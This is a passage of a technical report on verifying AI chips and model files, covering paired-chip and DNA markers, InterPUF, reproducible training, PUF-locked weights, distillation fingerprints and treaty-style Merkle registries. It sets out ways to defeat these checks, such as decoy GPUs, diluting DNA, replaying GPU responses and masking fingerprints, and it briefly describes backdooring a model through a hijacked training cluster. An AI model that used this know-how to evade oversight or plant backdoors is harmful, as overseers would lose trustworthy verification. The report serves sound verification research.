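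The randomness comes from oxide breakdown, the permanent damage that too much voltage does to a transistor's insulating layer. Each bit uses four transistors, two on each chip, with metal lines connecting them across the border. An LED shines on photodiodes in the chips, and the photodiodes supply the energy to stress the transistors until one breaks down. Small manufacturing differences decide which one fails first. Tidwell (2026) explains in *MIT Pioneers Two-Chip Authentication to Secure Cryptographic Schemes* that the circuit then causes a complementary failure on the other chip, so the two chips record opposite bits. Each chip keeps its record permanently after the saw cuts the metal lines.

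The prototypes came from a 65-nanometre process and had 1,024 of these cells per chip. The fingerprints of paired chips matched in 98.4 per cent of positions on average, so about 16 bits differed. Unrelated chips differed in about half their bits, or 512. A single chip had an error rate of 0.4 per cent, or about four bits per reading.

An earlier version, *Twin physically unclonable functions based on aligned carbon nanotube arrays*, used nanotubes whose properties are the same along their growth direction but vary randomly across it. Two rows of transistors on the same tubes therefore share a fingerprint.

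A fingerprint of 1,024 fixed bits is a weak PUF, so the chips can't send it to each other in the open. They can use it to derive a common key, with helper data to correct the mismatches. If the mismatches are independent and the chips use seven cells for each bit of a 128-bit key, the key takes 896 cells, and about 3 pairs in 10,000 would derive different keys. The factory could find and discard those pairs.

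### A partner chip for every GPU

Lee and colleagues had small devices in mind, such as a sensor pill and the skin patch that receives its signals. MIT News describes the technique as suited to pairs of devices that are not interchangeable and have little power to spare. Applying it to GPUs is therefore an extrapolation from their work.

A verifier in Washington could keep the partner of a GPU in Malaysia. To check the GPU, the verifier sends it a random number, n. The GPU combines n with the common key, K, and returns the hash

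r = H(K ‖ n)

The partner chip does the same calculation, and the verifier accepts the GPU if the results agree. No server stores an expected response, and no issuer has to sign a certificate. The check uses only a hash function, so a quantum computer would not break it as it would break RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

The first difficulty is that a GPU's neighbour on the wafer is another GPU. To give the verifier a cheap partner, the manufacturer could make small security chips in pairs and put one of each pair in the GPU's package. But the holder could move that chip to a decoy unless something also protected its joint with the GPU. The manufacturer could instead place a small partner chip beside every GPU on the wafer, which would take up space and complicate the sawing.

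For 10,000 GPUs, the verifier would need 10,000 partners and an inventory showing which partner belongs to which GPU. Nobody can replace a partner that is lost or broken. Because each GPU would have only one partner, a second country that wanted to check the same GPUs would have to borrow the partners or ask the first country for the results. A chip has four edges, so in principle a factory could give it up to four partners, each with a different fingerprint, but Lee and colleagues' prototypes were pairs.

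The two chips also have the same key, so the verifier can calculate every answer the GPU would give. A correct answer convinces the verifier but not a third party, because the verifier could have produced it alone. In a dispute over a missing GPU, neither side could use past answers as evidence. They could use a signature made with the GPU's own certified key, because the verifier can't produce one.

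A certified key therefore looks like the better choice for remote checks of GPUs. Paired chips save power and circuitry, which matters in a pill but hardly at all in a GPU. Neither method stops a decoy from relaying n to the genuine chip.

### A pool of random DNA

A DNA marker can have many matching samples instead of two. DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. A machine builds many strands at once, adding one base at a time to each. If it adds a mixture of all four bases at a step, each strand receives one of them at random.

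In *Chemical unclonable functions based on operable random DNA pools*, Luescher, Gimpel and colleagues (2024) used DNA strands with 40 random positions, which allow about 10²⁴ different sequences. A single synthesis produced about 6 × 10¹⁶ different strands for less than $100. Ordering the same strands by sequence would cost about $3 quadrillion, since suppliers charge roughly $50,000 per million.

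Each strand has three random segments, the outer two for the challenge and the middle one for the response. Fixed sequences separate the segments, and a fixed "handle" at each end lets a laboratory copy all the strands without knowing what they contain.

To make a marker, the issuer takes a small sample of the original mixture, containing between 10⁸ and 2.6 × 10¹⁰ different strands. It then copies the strands with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard laboratory method that can double the DNA with every cycle of heating and cooling. This gave an average of about 16,000 copies of each strand. Chance determines which strands end up in the sample, so even someone with the rest of the original mixture can't make the same pool again.

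The challenge is a pair of primers, short pieces of DNA that start copying where they bind to a matching sequence. The verifier chooses 13 bases in the primers, which gives 4¹³, or about 67 million, possible challenges. In a pool of 10⁸ strands, one or two on average match a given challenge exactly. PCR copies these until they far outnumber the rest, and a sequencing machine reads their middle segments. Those sequences are the response, and nobody could have known them beforehand because they were synthesized at random.

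Luescher and colleagues took 39 readings and compared every pair. The average distance between responses was 0.1 in the 61 comparisons where the challenge and the pool were the same, and 0.5, as for unrelated strings, in the other 680. Their software classified all 741 comparisons correctly, even when two challenges differed by a single base. With no errors in 680 comparisons, the false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 0.4 per cent, and the comparisons were not independent because they reused the same 39 readings. The wide gap between the distances is stronger evidence than the perfect score.

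### Copying the pool and then locking it

Luescher and colleagues copied one pool five times, making each copy from the one before. The final copy still gave nearly the same response to the same challenge. Each round produced enough DNA for about 200 readings, so they estimate that the pool could support more than 6 × 10¹³ readings.

The issuer can therefore give many people samples of the same marker. Once it has enough samples, it locks the pool. An enzyme cuts off the handles, and the issuer then caps the shortened ends with modified bases that nothing can attach to. Primers for individual challenges still work, but PCR can no longer copy the whole pool. Luescher and colleagues sent a locked sample to an outside company, which tried to attach new ends to the strands and failed.

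Each ordinary PUF is one of a kind, so the issuer has to record its responses before handing it over. With DNA, any user with a sample can ask to be recognised, and the others can run the same challenge on their own samples. Luescher and colleagues present this as a way for a group of equals to check each other without a secret database. The issuer limits the total number of readings, because every reading uses up some of the sample.

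### Three properties and how to measure them

Two of the same researchers, Anne Luescher and Robert Grass, helped write a framework for judging such markers. Walter, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Framework for Chemical Functions*, define three properties:

- Robustness is the probability that a second reading of the same challenge, after error correction, gives the same output as the first.
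- A marker is (τ, q)-unclonable if an attacker who has measured at most q challenges has a probability of at most τ of building a counterfeit that gives the right output for a new, random challenge.
- It is (σ, q)-unpredictable if such an attacker has a probability of at most σ of calculating the right output, with or without a counterfeit.

A marker could be hard to clone and still easy to predict, for instance if its composition were simple to measure but very expensive to reproduce. Such a marker would be enough for an inspector who examines the object in person, but not for a remote check or for two parties who want to derive a secret key from their samples.

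Walter and colleagues calculate the robustness of the DNA pools from the published data. The software converts each reading into a string of 255 bytes, and about 17 per cent of the bytes differ between two readings of the same challenge. The error correction can repair up to 111 wrong bytes. If X is the number of wrong bytes and the errors are independent, the robustness is

P(X ≤ 111) = Σ C(255,k) × 0.17ᵏ × 0.83²⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 111

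On average 43 bytes are wrong, which leaves a large margin before failure. Walter and colleagues give the probability of failure as 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, although this formula gives about 10⁻²³. The difference does not matter in practice, because a contaminated sample or a mislabelled tube is far more likely than a failure at either rate. Walter and colleagues also note that real errors are probably not independent.

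A wrong pool is very unlikely to pass. Two unrelated strings agree in only about one byte in 256, and a counterfeit has to agree in at least 144 of the 255 bytes. Walter and colleagues put the chance that another random pool would do so at less than 10⁻²⁸⁰. But this figure is for an attacker who has taken no readings, and a GPU's holder would have the marker.

An attacker who has taken readings knows those responses and perhaps something about similar challenges. Luescher and colleagues describe the responses to challenges that differ by one base as completely unrelated. Walter and colleagues found a slight connection in the same data, since such responses differed in about 89 per cent of bytes instead of the expected 99.6 per cent. To be safe, they assume that an attacker who has measured one challenge can also predict the 39 others that differ from it by one base. After q readings, the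 chance of predicting a new response is then at most about

σ = (1 + 40q) / 4¹³

With 200 readings, about what one batch of DNA allows, this is roughly 1 in 8,000. Reaching 6 per cent would take 100,000 readings. If knowing one response also helped with challenges that differ by two bases, 100,000 readings could be enough to predict the response to any challenge.

### Dilution, amplification and rebuilding

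Walter and colleagues name three general ways to counterfeit a chemical marker. The simplest is dilution, in which a counterfeiter takes some of the DNA from a genuine product and spreads it over several fakes, all of which then give correct responses. The issuer can publish how much DNA a genuine product should contain, so that an inspector notices if there is too little.

The second is amplification, which means chemically copying the whole pool. Locking is meant to prevent this, but the protection depends on what laboratories can do with the shortened strands. Walter and colleagues assume locking works and leave it out of their mathematics.

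The third is to read all the strands and build them again, which costs more as the pool grows. Most of the costs in the table below are this report's own calculations from two prices given by Luescher and colleagues. One is the lowest price they cite for making DNA, $0.00001 per base, with 100 bases per strand. The other is the $50,000 per million strands that suppliers charge for large orders.

| Different strands in the pool | Reads needed to see every strand | Cost to rebuild, lowest price | Cost to rebuild, supplier price |
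|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1.8 billion | $100,000 | $5 million |
| 1.6 × 10⁹ | 34 billion | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 625 billion | $26 million | $1.3 billion |

A smuggler might pay $100,000 to forge a pool if it marked a thousand GPUs, though nobody would pay that to forge a handbag label. An issuer marking AI chips would therefore want one of the larger pools. The attacker would also have to sequence a locked pool, and Luescher and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper sequencing methods could make this easier.

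### DNA on a GPU

Neither group tested its markers on a chip. Walter and colleagues mention sealing the DNA in silica particles and mixing these into products such as food, textiles and critical components. By extension, a manufacturer could mix the particles into the glue that holds a GPU's die in its package.

This wouldn't protect the joint the way the glue tag does, because DNA gives the same response wherever it is. A holder could scrape out the glue, recover the particles, and put them in a decoy. The holder could also divide the particles among several decoys, and an inspector would have to measure the amount of DNA precisely to notice.

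If the manufacturer marks a whole shipment with one pool, the DNA can show only that a GPU belongs to that shipment. To identify individual GPUs, the manufacturer would need a separate pool for each one, and the verifier would need a labelled tube of each pool. These tubes would still be a set of enrolment records, although a thief couldn't copy them over a network.

Reading the DNA is also slow. In the published procedure, a laboratory selects the matching strands with PCR, runs three more rounds of PCR to prepare them for sequencing, purifies the DNA between steps, and sequences it. Luescher and colleagues call the delay a clear drawback for everyday use. For a GPU, someone would first have to remove the cooler and scrape off a sample, which might damage the package.

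Inspectors could limit the work by testing only some of the chips. If 5 per cent of the GPUs in a data centre were decoys, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Even so, DNA seems better suited to marking a seal, a shipping crate or a batch of components than a working GPU. Its main advantage over other markers is that several verifiers can each hold a sample of the DNA and check the same object independently.

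### Parts of one package that check each other

An AI chip's package usually contains several pieces of silicon, called chiplets. They sit on a base layer, called an interposer, which contains the wires between them. *InterPUF* proposes a way for chiplets to check each other in packages with parts from several suppliers, where one may be counterfeit or salvaged from an old product.

The marker is in the interposer. Signals race along pairs of equally long routes, and the winners give a string of bits. During enrolment, the interposer keeps the stable bits and hashes them to a fixed value, R. Each chiplet has an identifier, ID, and a secret from its supplier, S. It combines these with R in a commitment that ties it to this particular interposer:

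G = H(ID ‖ S ‖ R ‖ tag)

The tag is a label for the enrolment, and the interposer stores G. At a later check, the chiplet has to prove that it knows the ID and S behind G, but it shouldn't reveal them to the interposer. The interposer shouldn't reveal R or G either. They solve this with a joint computation called a garbled circuit:

1. The interposer writes the calculation of G as a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts the table of inputs and outputs for every gate.
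2. It sends the chiplet these tables, with decryption keys that stand for its own inputs.
3. The chiplet gets the keys for its own inputs by oblivious transfer, a method that doesn't reveal to the interposer which keys it received.
4. The chiplet works through the circuit, decrypting one entry per gate, and returns the result.
5. The interposer decodes the result, which contains only a yes or no and a token for this session.

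The token also depends on a fresh random number, so an old token is useless. *InterPUF* estimates that the exchange takes between 5 and 30 microseconds, nearly all of it for sending up to a megabyte of encrypted tables. In the five chip designs tested, one of them an open AI accelerator from Nvidia, the routes and the marker would add at most 0.23 per cent to the area. The encryption circuit would add between 0.5 and 2 per cent to the area of each chiplet. All of these results come from design software and simulations.

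For an AI chip, the check could detect a swapped GPU die by showing whether the die is still on the interposer it left the factory with. But the inspector takes no part in the computation and learns only that the package reports a match, which a decoy could also do. The report is useful only if something the inspector already trusts, such as a certified key in the interposer, signs it. *InterPUF* also needs an interposer with switchable routes, but most interposers today have fixed wiring.

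*InterPUF* claims to work without a central anchor of trust, but its enrolment requires one. A test facility measures the interposer under trusted conditions, a security module signs a record for each device, and the record goes to the designer's own repository. The joint computation also assumes that all parts follow the protocol, but a tampered interposer could encrypt a different circuit that reveals the chiplet's secret.

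One part of the design comes closer to working without a reference. The interposer sets two nominally equal routes to their slowest configuration, then speeds up the slower one stage by stage until it becomes the faster of the two, and repeats this for many pairs. On an untouched interposer, the number of stages should be similar for every pair, so a hidden circuit that slows one route would stand out. Because the test compares parts of the same object, in principle it doesn't need an earlier reading, although the design still stores the enrolment values in the designer's repository. The test can detect an alteration to the interposer but not its replacement with another intact one.

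### Who could have kept an extra copy

A check against a matching object is only as reliable as the assurance that nobody else has a third matching object. With paired chips, the buyer has to trust the foundry completely on this, because Lee and colleagues create the fingerprint before the chips leave the foundry. They do so because nobody knows what may happen to the chips afterwards.

The present design immediately converts the random breakdown into digital data. A factory that read this data during testing would need to store only 128 bytes per pair, or 128 megabytes for a million pairs. It could then load the data into a decoy's ordinary memory. It might even make a third chip with the same fingerprint, since some permanent memories already store data by breaking chosen oxides. Neither genuine chip would show any sign of the copying. Lee has suggested that later versions could keep the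 shared randomness in the transistors themselves. Ruonan Han, a senior member of the group, calls the digital version a preliminary trial and says the group is looking for analogue secrets that can be "only duplicated once".

With DNA, an extra copy is even easier to make. Before locking the pool, the issuer can set aside a drop and later use it to make any number of genuine samples. Witnesses could watch the enzyme cut off the handles, but they couldn't know whether someone had already taken a drop. In *InterPUF*, the secrets are ordinary numbers, so a supplier could keep a copy of a chiplet's ID and S, and the test facility could record R.

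The verifier can avoid trusting the issuer by making its own DNA pool. An inspector would apply the DNA to the GPUs on the first visit, take a reference tube home, and compare samples on later visits. The holder might then object that the inspector could put the same DNA on a GPU found elsewhere and accuse the holder of selling it.

The two sides could instead each make and lock a pool, then mix the two pools in front of both delegations. Neither side could reproduce the mixture from its own half. If both halves contribute equally to a response, a forgery made from one half would match the genuine mixture in roughly a third of the bytes, which is too few for the error correction, which needs 56 per cent. Nobody has tested such a mixture. One half might dominate the response to some challenges, so an inspector would have to use several.

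The reference tube would remain a danger, because whoever has it can put its contents on a decoy. The two sides would have to keep it under joint seal and open it only together.

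## Marking model files, which have no physical structure of their own

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, mostly weights, the values that training adjusts. A perfect copy has no fibres, delays or scratches to distinguish it from the original. A physical marker can therefore identify only a drive that carries the file, a chip that runs it, or an event, such as a particular chip loading the file on a particular day.

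A verifier may want to know whether anyone has altered a model file, who made it, which device may run it, and which device it leaked from. A digital signature can establish the first two without any marker. Markers help with the last two, but only to a limited extent.

### Signed hashes

A developer can sign the hash of a model file, together with a description, just as an issuer signs the reading of a marker. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash, which won't match the signed one if even one bit of the weights has changed. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, so a developer can give an auditor the hash of a secret model and let an inspector compare the file with it later. For files, a signed hash serves the first two functions of a registry, supplying the expected value and authenticating the file's origin.

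The hashes must match exactly, which causes problems when developers convert their models. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster. Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that the quantised model behaves differently but often keeps the original's name. Its hash changes even though nobody has tampered with it. Most conversions give the same output each time, so a verifier who has the original can repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

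A thief can defeat a hash check by changing one weight in its last decimal place. A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but files with different hashes can still have the same origin. The thief can also replace the developer's signature with another, because a signature shows only who vouches for a file.

A signed hash can show who published a file, but not whether the file is safe. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that could run malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

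### Why training rarely gives the same file twice

With ordinary software, an independent party can often compile the published source code and compare the result with the distributed file. This rarely works for a trained model, mainly because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the sum is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

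A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. The order in which it combines the parts can depend on the chip model, the number of chips, and which thread finishes first. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further causes of differing results. Some hardware rounds once when it multiplies and adds, while other hardware rounds twice, and different makers' random number generators produce different numbers from the same seed.

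These differences start in the last digits but can grow, because each training step builds on the one before. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), reruns of one configuration with the same seed differed in prediction error by up to about 0.02 nats. Models this close may perform almost equally well, but their files have different hashes.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attack in which someone takes over a legitimate training cluster and gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The finished file still gets a valid signature. An auditor who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different hash, but the hash would have differed without the backdoor too, so the mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. Signed records of how a developer made a model don't solve this problem, because the verifier then has to trust whoever signed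 them.

### Making training repeatable

Developers can make training repeatable, and on a fixed set of machines this slows it only slightly. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of 2 per cent for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software. To repeat the training, an auditor would need the same kind of chips in the same arrangement. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use exact agreement between runs to find bugs in the production training of large language models (*OpGuard*). Some of them work at ByteDance, so exact comparison is probably practical at large scale, at least inside one company.

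Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that outsiders could check the training on different hardware. Their software fixes the order of every calculation, so an auditor can replay any training step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step, and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step. The training took about 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100s and ran about five times slower than with standard software.

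At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, the run had roughly 85,000 steps, and a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay each one. Replaying them all would take almost two and a half years, so they want many auditors to share the work. The auditors would have to cover every step between them, because if a dishonest developer had falsified ten, replaying 1,000 at random would give only an 11 per cent chance of finding one. Even a few falsified steps could matter, since Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor.

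The extra computing time needed to get identical results on different chips is falling. Rhyner and colleagues got identical results from AMD and Nvidia chips in 200-step training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. On the AMD chips, training steps took 12 to 77 per cent longer with their exact method than with an inexact version, depending on the model and the size of its inputs. Their method guarantees each sum separately, so a longer run should be just as exact.

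Secrecy is the harder obstacle for the most capable models, because auditors need the training data and intermediate weights, which developers rarely share. Without them, auditors can use a hash to check that a file is intact, but they have to trust the signer about how the developer made it.

### Marked drives and sealed modules

A developer who ships weights on a drive can use the drive's memory chips as the marker, because most modern drives use flash memory, which has random physical structure. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 PUFs that software can read from existing hardware. A program reads one kind by writing to the same pages of flash memory repeatedly until some bits flip, in a pattern that depends on the chip.

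In the cited tests, patterns from different flash chips differed in 42 per cent of positions on average, and repeated readings of the same chip differed in 12.6 per cent. The gap is wide enough to identify a drive, but each reading takes minutes and wears out the memory. The software that reads the patterns also needs direct access to the flash chips, which a drive's controller normally hides.

Even a perfect marker would not detect copying, and someone can copy a one-terabyte model in 200 seconds at 5 gigabytes a second. A seal over the drive's data connectors helps more, because if it is intact on arrival, probably nobody plugged the drive in on the way. It can't show whether an employee copied the file before the drive was sealed.

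A sealed module that holds the weights and returns only the model's answers is safer, since nobody has to take the file out to use it. But the developer could have kept other copies, and a user could still train an imitation on the answers.

### Weights that run on only one chip

A PUF can restrict a model to one chip by supplying the key that decrypts the weights. After correcting the noise in its PUF reading, the chip has a stable secret, R. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* gives a formula for deriving an activation key from such a secret:

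K = KDF(R ‖ ID)

Here KDF is a one-way function for making keys, and ID is a label for whatever the key protects. The paper applies the formula to circuits that work only with the right key, but the formula also suits model weights. If ID names the model, the chip derives a different key for each model.

*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) describes the procedure for a chip that stores weights as electrical resistances. The owner encrypts the weights with a key from the chip's PUF and delivers them with the challenge that produced the key. The chip applies the challenge, recreates the key and decrypts the weights. Another chip would get a different key from the same challenge and decrypt the file to noise. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) cites an earlier scheme, from 2018, for licensing neural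 networks per device.

For a large data centre, encrypting the file separately for every chip would be clumsy. With a one-terabyte model and 10,000 chips, the owner would have to produce 10 petabytes of different files. *RBNN* (2021), a design for small devices, combines the device's key with a second key that the owner issues. By the same principle, the owner of a large model could encrypt it once with a key M and give each chip i a short string:

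Uᵢ = M ⊕ Kᵢ

The chip recreates Kᵢ and calculates M = Uᵢ ⊕ Kᵢ, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. All chips can then use the same file, but an attacker who extracts M from one of them can decrypt every copy. The owner also needs a secret list of the keys Kᵢ, which is a small registry. If each chip has a certified public key, the owner doesn't need the list, because the owner can encrypt M with a chip's public key and only that chip can decrypt it.

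Some designs scramble only part of a model to save time. Li and Merchant describe one by Jiang and colleagues that changes the normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady size. The model is accurate only on a chip whose PUF can undo the change. These layers hold a tiny share of a large model's weights, so a thief who has the other weights could probably relearn the missing ones with modest training. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) presents an attack on a scheme that uses a PUF key to transform the weights of very simple networks. The attack works whatever type of memory the device uses.

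Full encryption works on models of any size, because the cipher treats weights like any other data. It doesn't reduce accuracy, since the right key restores every bit. However, the decrypted weights of a large model are hard to keep secret. They don't fit on the die, so the GPU stores them in neighbouring memory chips, and the model usually runs on several GPUs that exchange data. Anyone who can read the decrypted weights there can copy them without the key. The owner also has to authorise a new chip after every repair.

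The chip's own circuits must derive the key. Li and Merchant list a GPU PUF that software reads by running matrix multiplications too fast and recording the errors. Readings of one GPU differed by about 10 per cent and readings of different GPUs by about 56 per cent, which is easily enough to tell GPUs apart. But the suspected party in a data centre controls the driver, and Li and Merchant warn that an attacker with that control may be able to repeat the query, record the responses and replay them.

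### Recording which model a chip has loaded

Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, discuss tying a model's hash to the hardware, so that a device runs the model only if both the file and the device's software are in an approved state. The device can protect the approved hash with a key from its PUF. Alternatively, it can use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can update but not overwrite. Each update combines the register's old value, P_old, with the hash of the newly loaded file, h:

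P_new = H(P_old ‖ h)

The final value depends on everything the machine has recorded since it started and the order in which it was recorded. If the TPM signs this value together with a fresh random number from the verifier, the verifier can check the value against a list of approved files.

Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi rate TPMs as strong in supporting model integrity and silicon PUFs as moderate to strong, but consider PUFs better suited to cheap devices. Their paper surveys small connected devices and has no experiments of its own, so it gives no model sizes or accuracy figures. Hashing works the same way for a large model, though, and doesn't change its weights.

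### Tracing a leaked model to a device

Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, and a thief can use it to copy someone else's model without taking the file. In *PDF* (short for "PUF-based DNN fingerprinting"), Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mark the teacher's outputs so that the student inherits the mark.

For each input, a classifier computes a score for every possible answer. The device changes the score zᵢ according to a bit kᵢ of its PUF key:

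zᵢ′ = zᵢ + ε(1 − 2kᵢ)

A bit of 0 raises the score by a small amount ε, and a bit of 1 lowers it by the same amount. The student learns the shifted scores. To check a suspicious model, the owner gives it and the original teacher the same inputs and subtracts one set of scores from the other. A neural network estimates the key from the differences, and a program picks the closest key in the owner's database.

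Lyu and colleagues first tested this with simulated PUF keys, in which 5 per cent of the bits flipped at random. The teacher models had about 1.3 million parameters and the student models fewer than a million, judging by their layers. Both classified small images into 10, 20 or 50 categories.

Later in the year, *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used key bits from a real field-programmable gate array and teacher models with up to 21 million parameters. In the table, a failure means the program recovered the wrong key.

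| Test | ε | Student's accuracy without mark | With mark | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated PUF, 10 categories | 0.02 | 82.4% | 81.7% | 15% |
| Simulated PUF, 10 categories | 0.05 | 82.4% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Simulated PUF, 20 categories | 0.05 | 64.2% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Simulated PUF, 50 categories | 0.05 | 52.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Real PUF, 20 categories, 21-million-parameter teacher | 0.05 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 44% |
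| Same | 0.10 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Real PUF, 20 categories, 3.5-million-parameter teacher | 0.09 | 50.7% | 50.2% | 0% |

All the real key bits came from a single device. Lyu and colleagues cut its 1,024-bit reading into shorter keys to represent different devices, which gives at most 51 keys of 20 bits. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure how much real devices differ. With 10,000 devices and random 20-bit keys, mistakes would be common. If two bits of the recovered key were wrong, about two other devices would match it at least as well as the correct one.

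They tested fine-tuning on a network that turns an image into 64 numbers. They still identified the right key every time after 50 more rounds of training on similar images, and about 90 per cent of the time after 50 rounds on a different set of images. Adding random noise to the network's output reduced success to about 70 per cent but also made its reconstructed images noticeably worse. Neither paper tested pruning, which removes weights that contribute little.

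A thief who knows the method wouldn't need to retrain. The mark shifts the scores by the same amounts for every input, so the thief can add shifts of their own. With the 21-million-parameter teacher, a shift of 0.10 was enough for tracing, and accuracy was still 70.8 per cent at 0.25. Suppose the thief randomly adds or subtracts 0.15 for each category. Because 0.15 is larger than 0.10, the thief's choice always determines the direction of the total shift, which is at most 0.25. The owner would recover a random key, and accuracy should hardly fall.

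The results probably don't carry over to large language models. These models score many thousands of word pieces, which leaves room for long keys, but most services return text rather than a full set of scores. Raising a rare word piece's score by 0.1 makes it only about 10 per cent more frequent. A piece that normally occurs ten times in a million would occur about eleven times, while chance alone changes the count by about three. The owner would have to combine evidence from a great many word pieces, and further training on other text could easily change their frequencies by more than 10 per cent.

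The method also doesn't mark the weights file itself. The device adds the shifts when it runs the model, so someone who copies the file from a drive gets an unmarked copy. An owner could instead put a different watermark in each customer's weights, which needs no PUF. Lyu and colleagues note that fine-tuning or distillation can erase such watermarks, and two customers could find the differences by comparing their files.

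### From the training cluster to the inference chip

Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas and sends it on a drive to the data centre in Malaysia, where a certified chip will run it. An auditor in another country wants to track the file. The table assumes that the chip protects its private key and accurately reports what it loads.

| Stage | Evidence | What it proves, and to whom | What remains unknown |
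|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | The developer signs the hash of the weights | To anyone with the public key: the developer vouches for exactly this file | How the developer trained the model, unless auditors can replay the steps |
| Encryption | The developer encrypts the file and signs the new hash | To the data centre: the encrypted file is the one the developer sent | Whether unencrypted copies remain in Texas |
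| Transport | The drive's flash pattern and seal match a signed record | To the data centre: the same drive arrived, apparently unopened | Whether anyone copied the file before sealing |
| Key release | The chip signs a fresh random number, and the developer encrypts the model's key for it | To the developer: only a chip that the manufacturer certified can recover the key | Where the chip is |
| Loading | The chip decrypts the file and signs its hash with the auditor's random number | To the auditor: this chip loaded this file | Whether other chips loaded it too |
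| Use | The auditor repeats some of the chip's calculations | To an auditor who has the weights: the answers came from this model | Which chip produced them |
| Leak | The developer finds a device's mark in a distilled copy | To the developer: the copy probably came from that device | Whether someone else planted the mark |

Repeating the chip's calculations runs into the same rounding problem as repeating the training. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating with whole numbers. An Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor, running a language model of half a billion parameters with identical weights, produced the same output hash. GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, gave the same results in all 46 layers whether it ran on one machine or several. An auditor without the weights would have to ask someone who has them to repeat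 the calculations.

The mark in a leaked copy is weak evidence to anyone but the developer, because the developer has every device's key and could train a student model to carry an innocent customer's mark. A court or foreign government would also want to know who else had access to the key database.

The loading reports show which certified chips have loaded the model, but they can't rule out that other machines have loaded it too, because a computer outside the scheme can run an unencrypted copy without sending a report.

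## Inspecting a data centre with records that both sides hold

Someone has to keep a list of chips to show that none is counted twice and to know which are stolen or have lost their export licences. Markers can't replace this list, but it doesn't have to belong to one trusted party. Two states that distrust each other can each hold a copy and check that the copies agree. Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and much of what they learned about tanks, missiles and warheads applies to chips.

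### What unique tags add to a count

*Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) considered a treaty that would limit more than 140,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons in Europe. Counting them all would have been slow and intrusive, so the paper proposed making one tag for each weapon the treaty allowed and attaching the tags to the weapons. An inspector who saw a single untagged tank would have proof of a violation without knowing the total.

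They also calculated how much it helps if nobody can copy the tags. Suppose a state is allowed 20,000 tanks at 50 sites and secretly adds 10 per cent more, painting the extra tanks with numbers already used on other tanks. Inspectors visit two sites a week and check a tenth of the tanks at each. They have a 1.4 per cent chance per week of seeing the same number twice, so they need about a year to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the violation. With tags that nobody can copy, the extra tanks have no valid tag, and a visit to one site has a 98 per cent chance of exposing the violation.

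Enrolled markers do the same for GPUs by turning a limit of 10,000 chips into a ban on any chip that isn't on the list.

### How two parties can keep one list

In the simplest method, each side reads every marker at enrolment and stores its own readings. Neither side can alter the other's copy, but the copies soon go out of date as the operator repairs, moves and scraps chips. The operator may also not want to reveal where every chip is.

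The operator can instead give the other side only a hash of the list, as a developer can with a secret model file. This hash commitment binds the operator to the list without revealing it, but the operator has to reveal the whole list to prove anything about it.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, solve this with a Merkle tree. For chips, the operator would first hash each chip's entry separately:

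leaf = H(random number ‖ serial number ‖ marker reading ‖ site ‖ status)

The random number stops the other side from guessing an entry and testing the guess against the hash. The operator then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

The operator hands over only this top hash. To reveal one chip among 10,000, it discloses that chip's entry and 14 other hashes, about 450 bytes in all. The other side can then recompute the top hash without learning anything about the remaining chips.

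Philippe and colleagues designed their tree for North Korea, which might refuse to hand over a list of its nuclear sites because the list could be used to target them. They divided the map into 151,200 points and gave each point its own leaf, even where there was nothing to declare. If the United States suspected a certain place, North Korea could open the leaf for that place and show whether it had declared a site there. A tree of chips could similarly have one leaf for each serial number, so that the operator could list each chip at only one site.

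To record changes, the operator can make a new tree each day and link it to the day before:

Cₜ = H(Cₜ₋₁ ‖ Rₜ)

Here Rₜ is the top hash of the day's tree and Cₜ is the value that both sides sign. This is an append-only log. Altering an old entry changes every later value, so the other side's signed copy exposes the change. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different inspectors, so the inspectors have to compare their latest values from time to time.

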